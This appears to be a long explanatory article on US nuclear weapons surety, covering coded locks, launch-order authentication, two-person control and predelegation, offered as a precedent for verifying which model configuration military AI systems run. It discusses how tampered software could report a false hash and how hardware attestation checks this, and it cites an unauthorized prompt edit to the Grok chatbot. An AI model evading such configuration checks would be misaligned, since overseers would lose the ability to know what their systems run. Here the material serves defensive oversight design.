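# Nuclear weapons surety and use-control codes as a precedent for verifying military AI configurations

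## Surety, use control and what counts as an authorized configuration

Nuclear weapons surety is the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, from design to use. Since the early 1960s the United States has pursued it with coded locks on weapons, launch orders that crews can authenticate, independent checks of software, and inspections of the units that hold the weapons. Armed forces that put artificial intelligence (AI) models into vehicles and aircraft now have the related problem of verifying what software each one is running. A staff officer might tell a commander that a thousand automated vehicles are all running approved model version 7, but that report would not establish what software is steering them. The officer may be reading from a database that somebody filled in at a depot, or the vehicles may be transmitting the label "version 7" because a file on board has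 that name.

The US nuclear community has no universally accepted definition of surety, according to a footnote in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The newest official definition, in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), is "the safety, security, and use control" of nuclear weapons. (The Energy Department designs and builds the weapons, and the Defense Department has custody of them for most of their lives.) Safety deals with lightning, fires and crashes, while security deals with theft, sabotage and loss of custody.

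Use control consists of the measures that allow authorized use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use. A measure that only delays an intruder is still useful because it gives guards time to recover the weapon. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024) adds that authorized use must be "timely", so a lock that the authorized crew cannot open in time also fails as use control.

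### The four surety standards

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), usually cited as Instruction 3150.02, took effect on 17 December 2024. It contains four standards, each of which calls for "positive measures", meaning design features, safeguards and procedures that exist expressly for safety, security and control. The measures must prevent:

1. "nuclear weapons involved in accidents or incidents, or jettisoned weapons" from giving a nuclear yield;
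2. "deliberate pre-arming, arming, launching, or releasing of nuclear weapons", unless forces are carrying out emergency war orders or act "when directed by competent authority";
3. "inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launching, or releasing" in "all normal and credible abnormal environments";
4. "unauthorized access or unauthorized actions, by physical or digital means", where the result could be the loss of a weapon or its unauthorized pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing.

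Pre-arming sets up a weapon so that arming, launching or releasing it starts the sequence towards detonation. Arming readies the weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system. An abnormal environment, such as a crash or a fire, is one in which nobody expects the weapon to stay fully reliable. The Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance that it will not occur.

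The words "by physical or digital means" are new. In the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), which the instruction replaced, the corresponding standard was to "ensure adequate security of nuclear weapons", with a pointer to a separate security directive. Deborah Rosenblum, a senior Pentagon acquisition official, said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The department changed them because the replacements for Cold War weapon systems increasingly rely on digital technology, which can bring its own vulnerabilities. "Digital means" covers logical access to information technology, operational technology and their interfaces, down to firmware, so the same standard now applies to altering a weapon system's software remotely and to physically breaking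 into a site.

The change is smaller in practice than it appears. The 2013 directive already required the services to certify software before nuclear operations, and the new wording makes this duty a standard. The new wording also has no effect until the department and the services publish their own implementing rules. The 2024 instruction's glossary still defines "unauthorized access" as close physical proximity to a weapon, so the phrase "unauthorized actions" has to cover remote intruders.

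### Always and never

All four standards are prohibitions, so a weapon that never worked would satisfy them, but the weapon must also work. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers much of the weapons' safety equipment, says in *Always/Never*, its announcement of a documentary, that policymakers wanted weapons that would always work if called upon and would never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. Insiders call this the always/never rule. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the political scientist Peter Feaver named the dilemma that follows from it.

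Safety and reliability can require different parts in a weapon, because reliability engineers focus on what has to work and safety engineers on how things fail. The Department of Defense describes modern US warheads as containing components that must function for a detonation but that fail early in an accident, leaving the weapon inert. Each of these components is another part that has to work when the weapon is used. Insensitive high explosive, which resists shock and heat, is heavier and bulkier than conventional high explosive, so some weapons don't use it.

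Before a weapon receives its enabling signals, designers must keep the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal environments, and one in a million per credible accident. The Department of Energy restated both limits in an August 2026 order. The use-control requirement shortly after them in that order has no numerical limit. This is reasonable, because the chance that a trusted officer will decide to misuse a weapon, unlike the chance that lightning will strike it, can hardly be estimated.

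The same conflict recurs in how forces deploy the weapons. Weapons that are ready at a moment's notice, or that fire automatically, are likelier to go off inadvertently, as the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* explains, while weapons wrapped in safeguards and cut off from their command network are likelier to be lost in a crisis before anyone can use them. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, work through the hardest case, which is predelegation: a president authorizes certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cuts them off from Washington. A code that only Washington holds would defeat the purpose. The commander must therefore possess everything needed to give a legitimate order, and it follows that he could make an unauthorized use look authorized to everyone below him. Predelegation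 buys "always" at the expense of "never". (They add a third demand, civilian control far stricter than for conventional arms, and call the whole a trilemma.)

People on the "always" side have sometimes resented the "never" side. In the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, former Sandia scientist William Stevens recalls that military officials reacted with antagonism to a safety briefing about bomber weapons because they believed there was already "enough safety". The briefing took some years to affect deployments.

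An enemy can also attack the "always" requirement. The Department of Energy calls this "denial of authorized use", and its definition includes even the perception that a system or critical component is not functioning properly. Anyone designing a version check for automated vehicles should account for this risk. If a vehicle stops whenever its software fails to match the approved record, an adversary who can cause mismatches, or false reports of mismatches, can stop the fleet. If the vehicle continues despite a mismatch, the check provides no protection. Someone has to decide in advance which the vehicle will do, and the right choice for a supply truck may be wrong for an armed drone.

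### Order, person and equipment

When officials say that a weapon is "under positive control", they conflate three questions: whether the order is genuine, whether the person is permitted, and whether the equipment is in its approved state. Confirming one of these does not confirm the other two.

Codes deal mainly with the order to use a weapon. Crews of land-based missiles and ballistic missile submarines cannot launch without a code from outside, and strategic bombers have a pre-arming circuit that also needs one. According to the Department of Defense, the code reaches them in an emergency action message once the president has authorized it. A crew can also check that a message is genuine against a sealed authenticator, a code kept in a sealed package for that purpose alone. A match is good evidence that the message came from someone who holds the corresponding codes, but it does not establish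 that the sender had the right to send it, as the case of the predelegated commander shows.

Before anyone starts nuclear duties, officials investigate their background, assess their medical fitness, read their personnel file, verify their qualifications and interview them. Officials also re-evaluate them periodically. Two-person control forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon, a code or a critical component, and both people must know the task well enough to detect a wrong act by the other. "Sigma 14" information concerns the weapons' vulnerability to deliberate unauthorized detonation, and the Department of Defense bars anyone with access to it from serving on a two-person team that could reach a weapon.

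The permissive action link (PAL), a device that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code, is also a permission control. Sandia describes it as an engineered barrier against an unauthorized person who has obtained a weapon. A correct code is evidence that someone entitled to release it has done so, but not that the aircraft's software or the rest of the weapon matches the approved design.

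Certification is a formal determination by a military department that procedures, people, equipment, software, facilities and organizations can safely perform their nuclear functions. The Air Force's strictest form for software, the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), is done by an organization independent of the developer, which also looks for sabotage. Because certification has to hold over time, the Department of Energy requires surveillance of the stockpile to ensure that use-control devices meet their specifications and that nobody has altered them. It also requires assessments that weapon systems, including their components and codes, are free of subversion. Seals serve a similar purpose in the field, as do surety inspections, in which examiners compare a unit's procedures, people, records and equipment with set standards.

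| Nuclear measure | Question it answers | What remains open after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitted launch code, sealed authenticator | Is the order genuine? | The sender's authority; the state of the equipment |
| Permissive action link | Has someone who controls the code given permission? | The state of everything outside the lock |
| Personnel screening | Is the person permitted? | The person's later conduct |
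| Two-person control | Is the permitted person acting correctly? | Faults that neither person can see |
| Software certification, including NSCCA | Does the software deserve approval? | Whether the copy in the field is the copy that the examiners studied |
| Seals, surveillance, surety inspections | Is the equipment still in its approved state? | Items and periods that nobody examined |

The thousand vehicles could therefore be running the wrong model even when the order is genuine and a properly screened operator enters the correct code. Two-person control is of limited help, because two attentive people can see a wrong cable but not a wrong parameter among several billion. Sampling can also miss the problem, because if ten of the thousand vehicles run a different model, an inspector who examines fifty at random has about a 60 per cent chance of finding none of them.

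### Weights, configuration, hash and attestation

The approved state of an AI system needs a more exact description than a label such as "Version 7". Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and a large model has billions of them. Together with the software that runs them, they determine the model's output for a given input. The model configuration is the weights plus everything else that shapes behaviour: the inference software (the program that does the calculations), the numerical precision, the instructions, the tools the model can operate, its reference data and its settings. Precision matters because engineers often round the weights to fewer digits to fit a model on a smaller chip, and the rounded model sometimes gives different answers.

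Two patrol vehicles can both run "version 7", with identical weights, and still behave differently because their written instructions differ. Suppose one is instructed to stop at a marked boundary until an operator approves the crossing, and the other to cross unless an operator objects within ten seconds. If an enemy jams the radio, the first vehicle waits at the boundary and the second crosses it. If the approving authority tested only the instruction to wait, the second vehicle is in a configuration that nobody approved.

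Something similar happened to a civilian product in May 2025. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up claims about violence against white South Africans. In a statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI traced this to an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt, its standing instructions, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions an incident in February that xAI had explained in the same way. Even a strict check of Grok's weights would not have covered the prompt. xAI promised tighter review and began to publish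 its prompts, so outsiders can read the instructions that the company says it uses, but they cannot tell from publication alone which instructions a running copy has loaded.

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and for practical purposes it changes whenever the file changes. A common type is 256 bits long even for a model of several hundred gigabytes, so an inspector can compare one short string with the approved record instead of comparing billions of numbers. The two patrol vehicles have the same hash if it is computed from the weights alone, but different hashes if the instructions are included. An authorized configuration therefore covers only what the approving authority chose to record, and an authority that records the weights alone has approved every set of instructions anyone might later write for them.

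The comparison also depends on who computes the hash, because a vehicle with corrupted software could transmit the value the inspector expects. Attestation, a signed report from a device's hardware stating which software it has loaded, is meant to prevent this. In a typical scheme, a chip in the vehicle holds a secret key that ordinary software cannot read. As the vehicle starts up, the hardware hashes each piece of software it loads. The inspector's computer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the hashes together with that number. The inspector's computer then verifies the signature and checks the hashes against the approved list. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The system's design determines what the report covers. If the hardware hashes the operating system but not the weights, a valid signature provides no evidence about the model. Instructions that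 arrive after start-up and changes to data in memory need separate checks.

Attestation and launch codes are easy to confuse because both rest on secrets. If headquarters sends an authenticated order to move the fleet from version 7 to version 8, the authentication is evidence that the order came from headquarters, but evidence that the vehicles switched has to come from the vehicles themselves.

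## 1945 to 1963: From civilian custody to coded locks

The United States first controlled its nuclear weapons by keeping them out of military hands. In August 1945, after the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, military leaders were planning to use a third bomb on 19 August when President Harry Truman told them not to use another without his explicit approval. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), control of nuclear material and weapons (The Republic of Agora, 2025). The president could transfer weapons to the armed forces when he thought national defense required it.

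The armed services soon asked Truman for custody of the weapons. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a meeting on 21 July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, at which Defense Secretary James Forrestal and the civilian heads of the Army and the Air Force argued for the transfer. According to the diary of the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, Truman answered that "this isn't a military weapon", because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. Three days later he announced that custody would remain civilian. He gradually relaxed his position on custody but kept his view of how the weapons should be used.

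The design of the early bombs made custody effective. Their nuclear material came in a removable capsule, which crews kept out of the weapon during most operations. Without the capsule, a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion, even if its high explosive burned or went off. An agency that held the capsules therefore controlled both permission to use the bombs and the equipment needed to use them. A full count of capsules in the vault was also good evidence that the bombs elsewhere were incapable of a nuclear explosion. Software has no equivalent, because copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and the count unchanged.

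### Sealed weapons and allied bases

Weapons with the nuclear material permanently sealed inside began to enter the stockpile in 1957, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001; "S2C" stands for safety, security and control). They needed less maintenance and crews could ready them faster, but they had no separate capsule that could be withheld. Civilian custody had already weakened in practice before these weapons replaced the old ones. Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force, had begun to keep some aircraft fuelled, loaded and on ground alert around the clock. For about a year it did this with older bombs whose capsules already sat in a mechanism that would insert them in flight. Stevens writes that nobody told the AEC. Safety reviewers studied only the new sealed bombs until heat from the capsules caused reliability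 problems on the alert aircraft.

Wider deployment in Europe began in early 1960, after new international agreements and changes to the atomic energy law. Some of the weapons were for North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) allies' aircraft and missile units. The law required American custody and control until hostilities began, and General Maxwell Taylor later advised President Kennedy that he could not transfer weapons to allies in peacetime without a treaty or an agreement approved by both houses of Congress (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*). Yet the allied missiles had to be ready for instant use. A contemporary account in the National Security Archive gives the example of the Thor missile, which British units operated even though only Americans were supposed to have custody of its warhead.

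*Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report by Sandia Corporation (now Sandia National Laboratories), concluded that dispersing nuclear weapons widely and keeping them on quick-reaction alert had greatly increased their exposure to accidental and deliberate unauthorized detonation. It divided the hazards into spontaneous equipment faults, faults caused by the environment, human accidents and deliberate unauthorized acts. The existing defenses against deliberate acts, such as seals on critical switches and two-person control, were mostly designed against accidents and were less effective against a person or group that wanted the weapon to detonate. The report's examples of deliberate acts included a crew acting on faulty local intelligence, sabotage, a psychotic act and the seizure of weapons deployed with allied forces.

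### Iklé's study

Fred Iklé had raised the problem three years earlier at RAND, a research organization that then worked for the Air Force. His *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, dated 15 October 1958, proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of environmental sensors, according to Wellerstein's summary (2018). Iklé later recalled, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, that the weapons had no safety locks until 1957, that sometimes a single airman might have had access to one, and that "one man alone" could have caused an unauthorized detonation. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* examined the political and military consequences of one such explosion, including the case in which an enemy sets off a weapon and makes it look like an American accident.

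Iklé's two remedies address different dangers. An environmental sensor keeps a weapon from arming until it detects the conditions of real delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile in flight. This protects against a handling mistake in a storage bunker, but does little against a crew that launches without orders, because an unauthorized flight produces the same acceleration as an authorized one. A lock that needs a code from someone outside the crew can stop them.

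The sensors came first. From 1959 Sandia ran a multimillion-dollar program to fit safety devices, mainly sensors, to all warheads bound for Europe. Stevens, who coordinated it, recalls that engineers called the devices "goofproofers", and that the nickname did not help win over the services. Someone told a Sandia manager that the Air Force had no personnel who goofed. Some of Sandia's own weapon designers also resented the program as an intrusion on their work.

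### The Joint Committee's tour

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, toured NATO's nuclear sites in late 1960. Their letter to President John F. Kennedy of 15 February 1961, signed by Representative Chet Holifield, mentions more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from the United Kingdom to Turkey. They drew his attention to accidental detonation and unauthorized use under a custody system they called "fictional" (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961), meaning that the United States had custody on paper but the host country in practice shared possession and control.

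A State Department summary of the committee's study, now in the National Security Archive, lists the operational problems. The members considered a Jupiter missile site in Italy vulnerable to sabotage. They opposed building five more Jupiter sites, for fifteen missiles, in Turkey because of the sites' vulnerability and the country's political instability. They wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, whatever the host government provided. They also wanted training manuals in the users' own languages, and a complete double set of communications networks for American and NATO forces in case political indecision in an emergency altered the signals. To prevent unauthorized use, they proposed "new means" of arming and disarming the weapons.

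The study offered six options for settling custody. They ranged from complete American possession, or a return to storing warheads apart from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, to transferring weapons to a NATO force or to individual allies. Another option was to continue the existing arrangement.

The State Department official who wrote the summary was not persuaded. He thought many of the members had come with preconceptions and found the examples of loose custody they hoped to find. They did have a position to defend, since they had fought the executive branch all year over a plan to put American Genie rockets on British fighters before any hostilities began. But they had also asked the Eisenhower administration to clarify the law on joint possession, and in December 1960 it refused because new legislation would limit American freedom of action. The administration therefore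 had its own reason to leave the law vague. The National Security Archive notes that Kennedy also wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law".

The tour also led to the technical idea. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory accompanied the members as scientific adviser. At a routine briefing earlier in 1960, two Sandia engineers had told him about a new switch to protect demolition charges against accidents. Soldiers set these charges in place, so a safety sensor has no distinctive flight to detect. Donald Wilkes had therefore invented an electromechanical switch that responded instead to a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon, which Stevens described as "a code but not in a cryptographic sense". After the trip Agnew realized that the same switch could also control use, by keeping a weapon inoperable until someone with authority supplied the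 pulses.

The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* dates a presidential memorandum on improving the security of NATO's weapons against unauthorized use to 6 April 1961, less than three months after Kennedy took office. Three high-level committees studied the question in 1961 and early 1962, and some of their reports did not recommend a lock because the members believed that guarding the weapons was enough. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, which OpEdNews reprinted from the National Security Archive, General Earle Partridge's committee found the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. It also noted that "permissive links" would strengthen control.

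### Wiesner's memorandum and Kennedy's choice

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, sent him a review of the technical options and their cost on 29 May 1962. It accompanies the presidential order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four objectives that a lock could serve, each technically harder than the one before:

1. to safeguard weapons against a single psychotic individual;
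2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
4. to make weapons unusable if an organized group or a foreign power seized them by force.

Wiesner explained only part of this ordering, but much of the rest follows from who must not have the code. Keeping the code from one disturbed person is enough to stop him, and Wiesner thought existing measures already met this aim at least in part. Legal control over an allied unit requires that no one in the unit have the code until an American releases it. In combat, the American custodian may himself act without authority, so a higher headquarters must hold the code and be able to transmit it in wartime. Captors would have both the weapon and time to work on it. Wiesner wrote that full protection against them would need further development,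 to ensure that a weapon would destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

Wiesner asked what the best available equipment could do and how soon the AEC could install it, rather than choosing among the objectives. The AEC recommended an electromechanical lock for aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles. The lock had to receive a preset number before the weapon would operate. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would get a mechanical combination lock as a stopgap. Wiesner expected the equipment to give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and to deter unauthorized use by military units. He proposed no equipment for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield weapon that might be deployed far forward.

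At his request the AEC estimated the cost and completion date of five programs:

| Alternative | Weapons to receive locks | Estimated completion | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey; bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
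| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | As III, plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | As IV, plus the American weapons in Britain and those for carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | About $23 million |

Kennedy chose the widest program. In National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM) 160, a presidential directive of 6 June 1962, he committed the government to procure locks for all weapons dispersed or to be dispersed to NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". The concern had begun with allied custody, but more than half of the estimated cost of Alternative V was for locks on weapons that American forces would use. The order therefore served Wiesner's third objective as well as the legal one. It did not cover weapons outside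 NATO commands, such as those of the bomber force at home. Kennedy also told the AEC to begin urgent research on more advanced locks, which later led to several generations of equipment.

### Objections and replies

The armed forces feared that the locks would reduce their readiness and independence, and that a malfunction would leave them with unusable weapons in a crisis.

Wiesner conceded that a weapon would not work if the number failed to arrive from a higher headquarters. But he argued that the number could go wherever an order to fire could go, and that any control at all presumably required such an order. If circumstances demanded, headquarters could release the number early to the American custodian in the field and "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today".

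This reply assumes reliable communications, although the Joint Committee had just identified communications as a problem, and Sandia's 1961 report had warned that an enemy might disable a significant part of the nuclear force by attacking or subverting the control system. Releasing the codes early removes that danger, but it also removes the protection against the custodian, and it is most likely to happen when tension is high and Wiesner's third objective matters most. The same lock can provide strict control or almost none, depending on where the code is kept. Similarly, if military vehicles accept only signed model updates, it is hard to judge how much control that rule provides without knowing who holds the signing key.

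The dispute over independence extended to the device's name. Sandia had called it a "prescribed action link", but Stevens reports that the services insisted on "permissive". Officers could more easily accept a lock that permitted use than one that prescribed it. The lock took little legal authority from them. Taylor advised Kennedy that a president could make weapons available to an American commander in peacetime while withholding the decision to use them. He also noted that the president could predelegate authority for defined contingencies. A coded lock physically enforced the distinction between having weapons and having authority to use them, so commanders lost the practical ability to act first and obtain authority afterwards.

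Wiesner answered the fear of malfunction by saying that the equipment was simple and that, by general agreement, it would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. Stevens writes that the locks' batteries and battery chargers developed reliability problems in Europe, and that two Sandia engineers there helped to calm "extreme resentment" among the military. The objectors had been right to expect malfunctions, but these problems are not evidence that the locks made the weapons themselves less reliable.

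Sandia also kept use control separate from accident safety, with no shared hardware inside the weapon. Both kinds of device are usually open switches in the arming circuits, but they should close at different times, so a single device could not do both jobs well. A safety switch should close as late as practical, after the weapon is irrevocably committed to its target. A use-control switch should close soon after proper authorization arrives, so that the force is ready.

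The argument that locks made wider dispersal politically acceptable was perhaps the most persuasive to the services. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans to install the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. A commander who wanted more weapons near the front therefore had a reason to accept the locks. Sandia had argued more generally in 1961 that more safety might make a higher degree of readiness tenable. The net effect on risk is hard to judge, because each weapon became harder to misuse while more of them went to exposed bases.

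### The date of installation

Accounts of the locks often repeat the claim that installation was complete by September 1962 and cost $23 million. That date is three months after Kennedy's order and nine months before the AEC expected to finish even the smallest program. The $23 million matches the AEC's advance estimate for the largest program, which it expected to finish in August 1964.

Later documents also contradict the September date. *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (Rizzuto, 2018) describes a memorandum of 22 March 1963 that made developing the NATO locks a matter of the highest national priority. An archival catalogue, SNAC's *Papers of President Kennedy*, identifies it as NSAM 230. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a letter of 22 July 1964 from the deputy secretary of defense to Bundy about the "modified installation" of locks on various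 weapon systems. The work therefore continued well after September 1962, although these documents do not establish when it ended. The government had not yet decided in August 1963 whether to install locks on the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States. Rizzuto's *NSA, Permissive Link for Minuteman* notes that the Defense Department was then waiting for a feasibility report.

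## 1962 to 1977: Authenticating launch orders, and the disputed Minuteman codes

The first Minuteman missiles went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, before the Defense Department had decided whether to fit them with coded locks. The force grew to 1,000 missiles during the 1960s. Two Air Force officers in an underground launch control center were responsible for ten missiles, each in its own silo, and five centers formed a squadron of fifty missiles. The Air Force relied mainly on procedures to keep these officers from launching on a forged order or without an order.

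### From the message to the key turn

An order to launch would have reached the crew as a coded voice message over a loudspeaker from Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the land-based missiles as well as the bombers. The loudspeaker had no button for replying to SAC headquarters, according to *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), a retired Air Force sergeant's tour of a center as it was in about 1968. He says this was because crews just did what SAC told them. A crew that doubted a message had to judge it with material already in the launch control center.

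That material was in a red metal box. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*, a history of the South Dakota missile sites, each officer put a padlock on the box at the start of a shift, so neither could open it alone. The box held the two launch keys and the sealed authenticators, which crews called "cookies". The padlocks guarded against a single officer who wanted to launch, or to read the codes early and help an outsider forge an order, but not against two officers working together.

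The crew then opened the authenticator and compared its code with the one in the message. A mismatch would indicate a forged or garbled message. An unbroken seal on the authenticator was evidence that nobody had read the code beforehand.

A code match was reliable evidence of a genuine order only if the codes had stayed secret. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) describes Christopher Cooke, an officer on the older Titan II missile who gave the Soviet Union launch codes and attack options that were common to the whole nuclear force. A match also did not show whether the order was a response to a real attack. In 1979 a forgotten tape that simulated a full-scale Soviet strike sent false data to all the major nuclear command centers. If a president had believed the data and ordered a launch, the order would still have passed authentication.

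Both officers had to agree that the message was authentic, which guarded against an honest misreading by one of them. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the commander calling out the characters while the deputy verified and repeated them. The deputy also enabled the missiles so that they would accept a launch command. A code controller quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling to cocking a single-action pistol. Enabling a missile does not launch it, but turning the keys has no effect until the missile is enabled.

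The officers strapped themselves into their chairs, inserted the keys and turned them at the same moment. The two switches were 12 feet apart, so a lone officer who had obtained both keys could not turn both. Two officers acting together could still complete the step, so a key turn counted only as a vote, and a second vote had to come from another launch center or an airborne command post. Crews also had an inhibit switch, which a safety rule required them to keep within instant reach.

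The two-vote requirement had a wartime exception, because an attack that destroyed four of a squadron's five centers would otherwise have left its fifty missiles useless. Blair explains that a timer allowed a single vote to launch the whole squadron after at least thirty minutes if no surviving crew vetoed it. Protection against two conspirators therefore depended on another crew noticing the vote and vetoing it in time. The normal launch sequence was much faster, taking under five minutes for the Minuteman II according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

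No step in this sequence checked whether the missile was in its approved state. Lights on the commander's console showed faults and readiness, but a missile could be on site without a warhead. Craig Manson, a former launch officer at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, told the National Park Service that the missile at one site, Delta-09, had no warhead for several years because the base used the site for training. He knew about Delta-09 but not which other missiles might lack warheads. A crew could have authenticated a genuine order, turned the keys in unison, obtained the second vote and launched a missile with no warhead.

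Equipment faults could also bring a missile closer to launch without any order. According to a 1962 crew manual quoted in Blair (2015), one alarm meant that "approximately half of the conditions required for launch have been satisfied". One more error or malfunction could then start a countdown. Authenticators did not address this hazard, which only monitoring and maintenance could control. Checking seals was one of the few parts of the crew's routine that concerned the equipment. In the Los Angeles Times article *'Peace Through Deterrence' in Underground Bunkers* (1988), an officer said that someone checked the seals over the keyholes for tampering every day.

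### Two-person control in practice

A year before the missiles went on alert, a study group under James Fletcher had questioned the reliance on two people. SAC required two people for almost every sensitive operation, which the group called a "rule of thumb". The U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) argued that Minuteman was a harder case than bombers because fifty missiles might launch at once, and that adequate safety required more than two people. It also proposed a barrier to keep the two officers from seeing each other during a launch, presumably to make it harder for one to pressure the other.

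The group's statistical argument applies to any rule that requires two people to agree. Suppose one officer in 10,000 would attempt an unauthorized launch. If the officers' decisions are independent, the chance that both members of a crew would do so is one in 100 million. If the second officer would go along half the time, the chance is one in 20,000. The group thought it was wrong to assume independence among people in similar surroundings, and noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. It also doubted the extremely small probabilities that engineers had calculated for an accidental launch, because the chance that they had overlooked the worst kind of failure was probably much higher.

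Boredom also weakened the officers' independence. Fletcher's group observed that in this post "the well done job is doing nothing". Former officers told the National Park Service about one who wanted to listen to a football game on the radio system that SAC used for unannounced checks. A colleague in another launch center posed as him to answer the check, then telephoned him with any information. The trick was harmless, but two-person control assumes that officers will not do each other such favors.

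Sleep was a more serious problem. Blair writes that crews slept on duty for years in violation of the rule and that the Air Force tolerated it. The Air Force later allowed one officer at a time to nap if the center's blast door was closed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that crews left the door open while one officer slept in two cases, and that the Air Force disciplined both officers each time. When one officer is asleep, the separated switches still prevent a lone launch, but nobody is watching the other officer.

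### Orders that the president gave in advance

Dwight Eisenhower approved guidelines for predelegation in May 1957 and detailed instructions to commanders in late 1959. A memorandum to the head of SAC, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, limited the authority to emergencies in which time "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the president" or a successor.

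The permission varied with the target, according to the National Security Archive's account of the declassified papers. Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president against incoming bombers, or against submarines about to fire at the United States. If Soviet strategic forces attacked the country or its troops abroad, a commander first had to "make every effort" to reach the president, as far as he could while preserving his command. If the president could not be reached and the United States itself was under attack, the head of SAC could order strikes on Soviet territory. Commanders overseas could strike the forces attacking them, but could strike the Soviet Union only if the United States was also under attack. Eisenhower did not want the authority to pass to lower-level commanders without specific presidential approval.

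John F. Kennedy's advisers recommended ending the practice. According to Blair, Kennedy neither revoked Eisenhower's letters nor issued his own, and General Thomas Power, who ran SAC during the Cuban missile crisis, was certain he had the authority. The National Security Archive treats Kennedy's conduct as a tacit reaffirmation. Lyndon Johnson approved much the same instructions in March 1964. Later that year he publicly denied that any such authority existed and did not correct the record.

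Launch codes could not enforce the limits in these instructions, because a missile crew could not verify that a general had tried to telephone the White House or that enemy missiles had struck the United States. Restraining a commander who misjudged the situation or lied about it was left to the commander himself and his staff.

An order could also be authentic and still carry out a bad instruction. Until October 1968, standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, shows that the instructions applied even if the attack was accidental or conventional, and regardless of which country was responsible. Johnson's advisers persuaded him to allow a limited response against the country responsible, and to answer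 a conventional attack with conventional forces. In the record of their meeting published by the National Security Archive, national security adviser Walt Rostow says of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." It is not publicly known whether any advance delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons remains in effect.

### The eight zeros

Bruce Blair, who later became a scholar of nuclear command, was an Air Force officer from 1972 to 1974. According to the National Park Service, he served as a launch officer for ten Minuteman II missiles and had backup responsibility for forty more. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that SAC had set the missiles' locks to eight zeros, that everyone knew the combination, and that the launch checklist required crews to check that no digit other than zero had been dialed into the enable panel. When Blair told Robert McNamara,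 defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's answer that an eight-zero code "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missile. Blair quotes the same answer with "enable or launch" instead of "enable".

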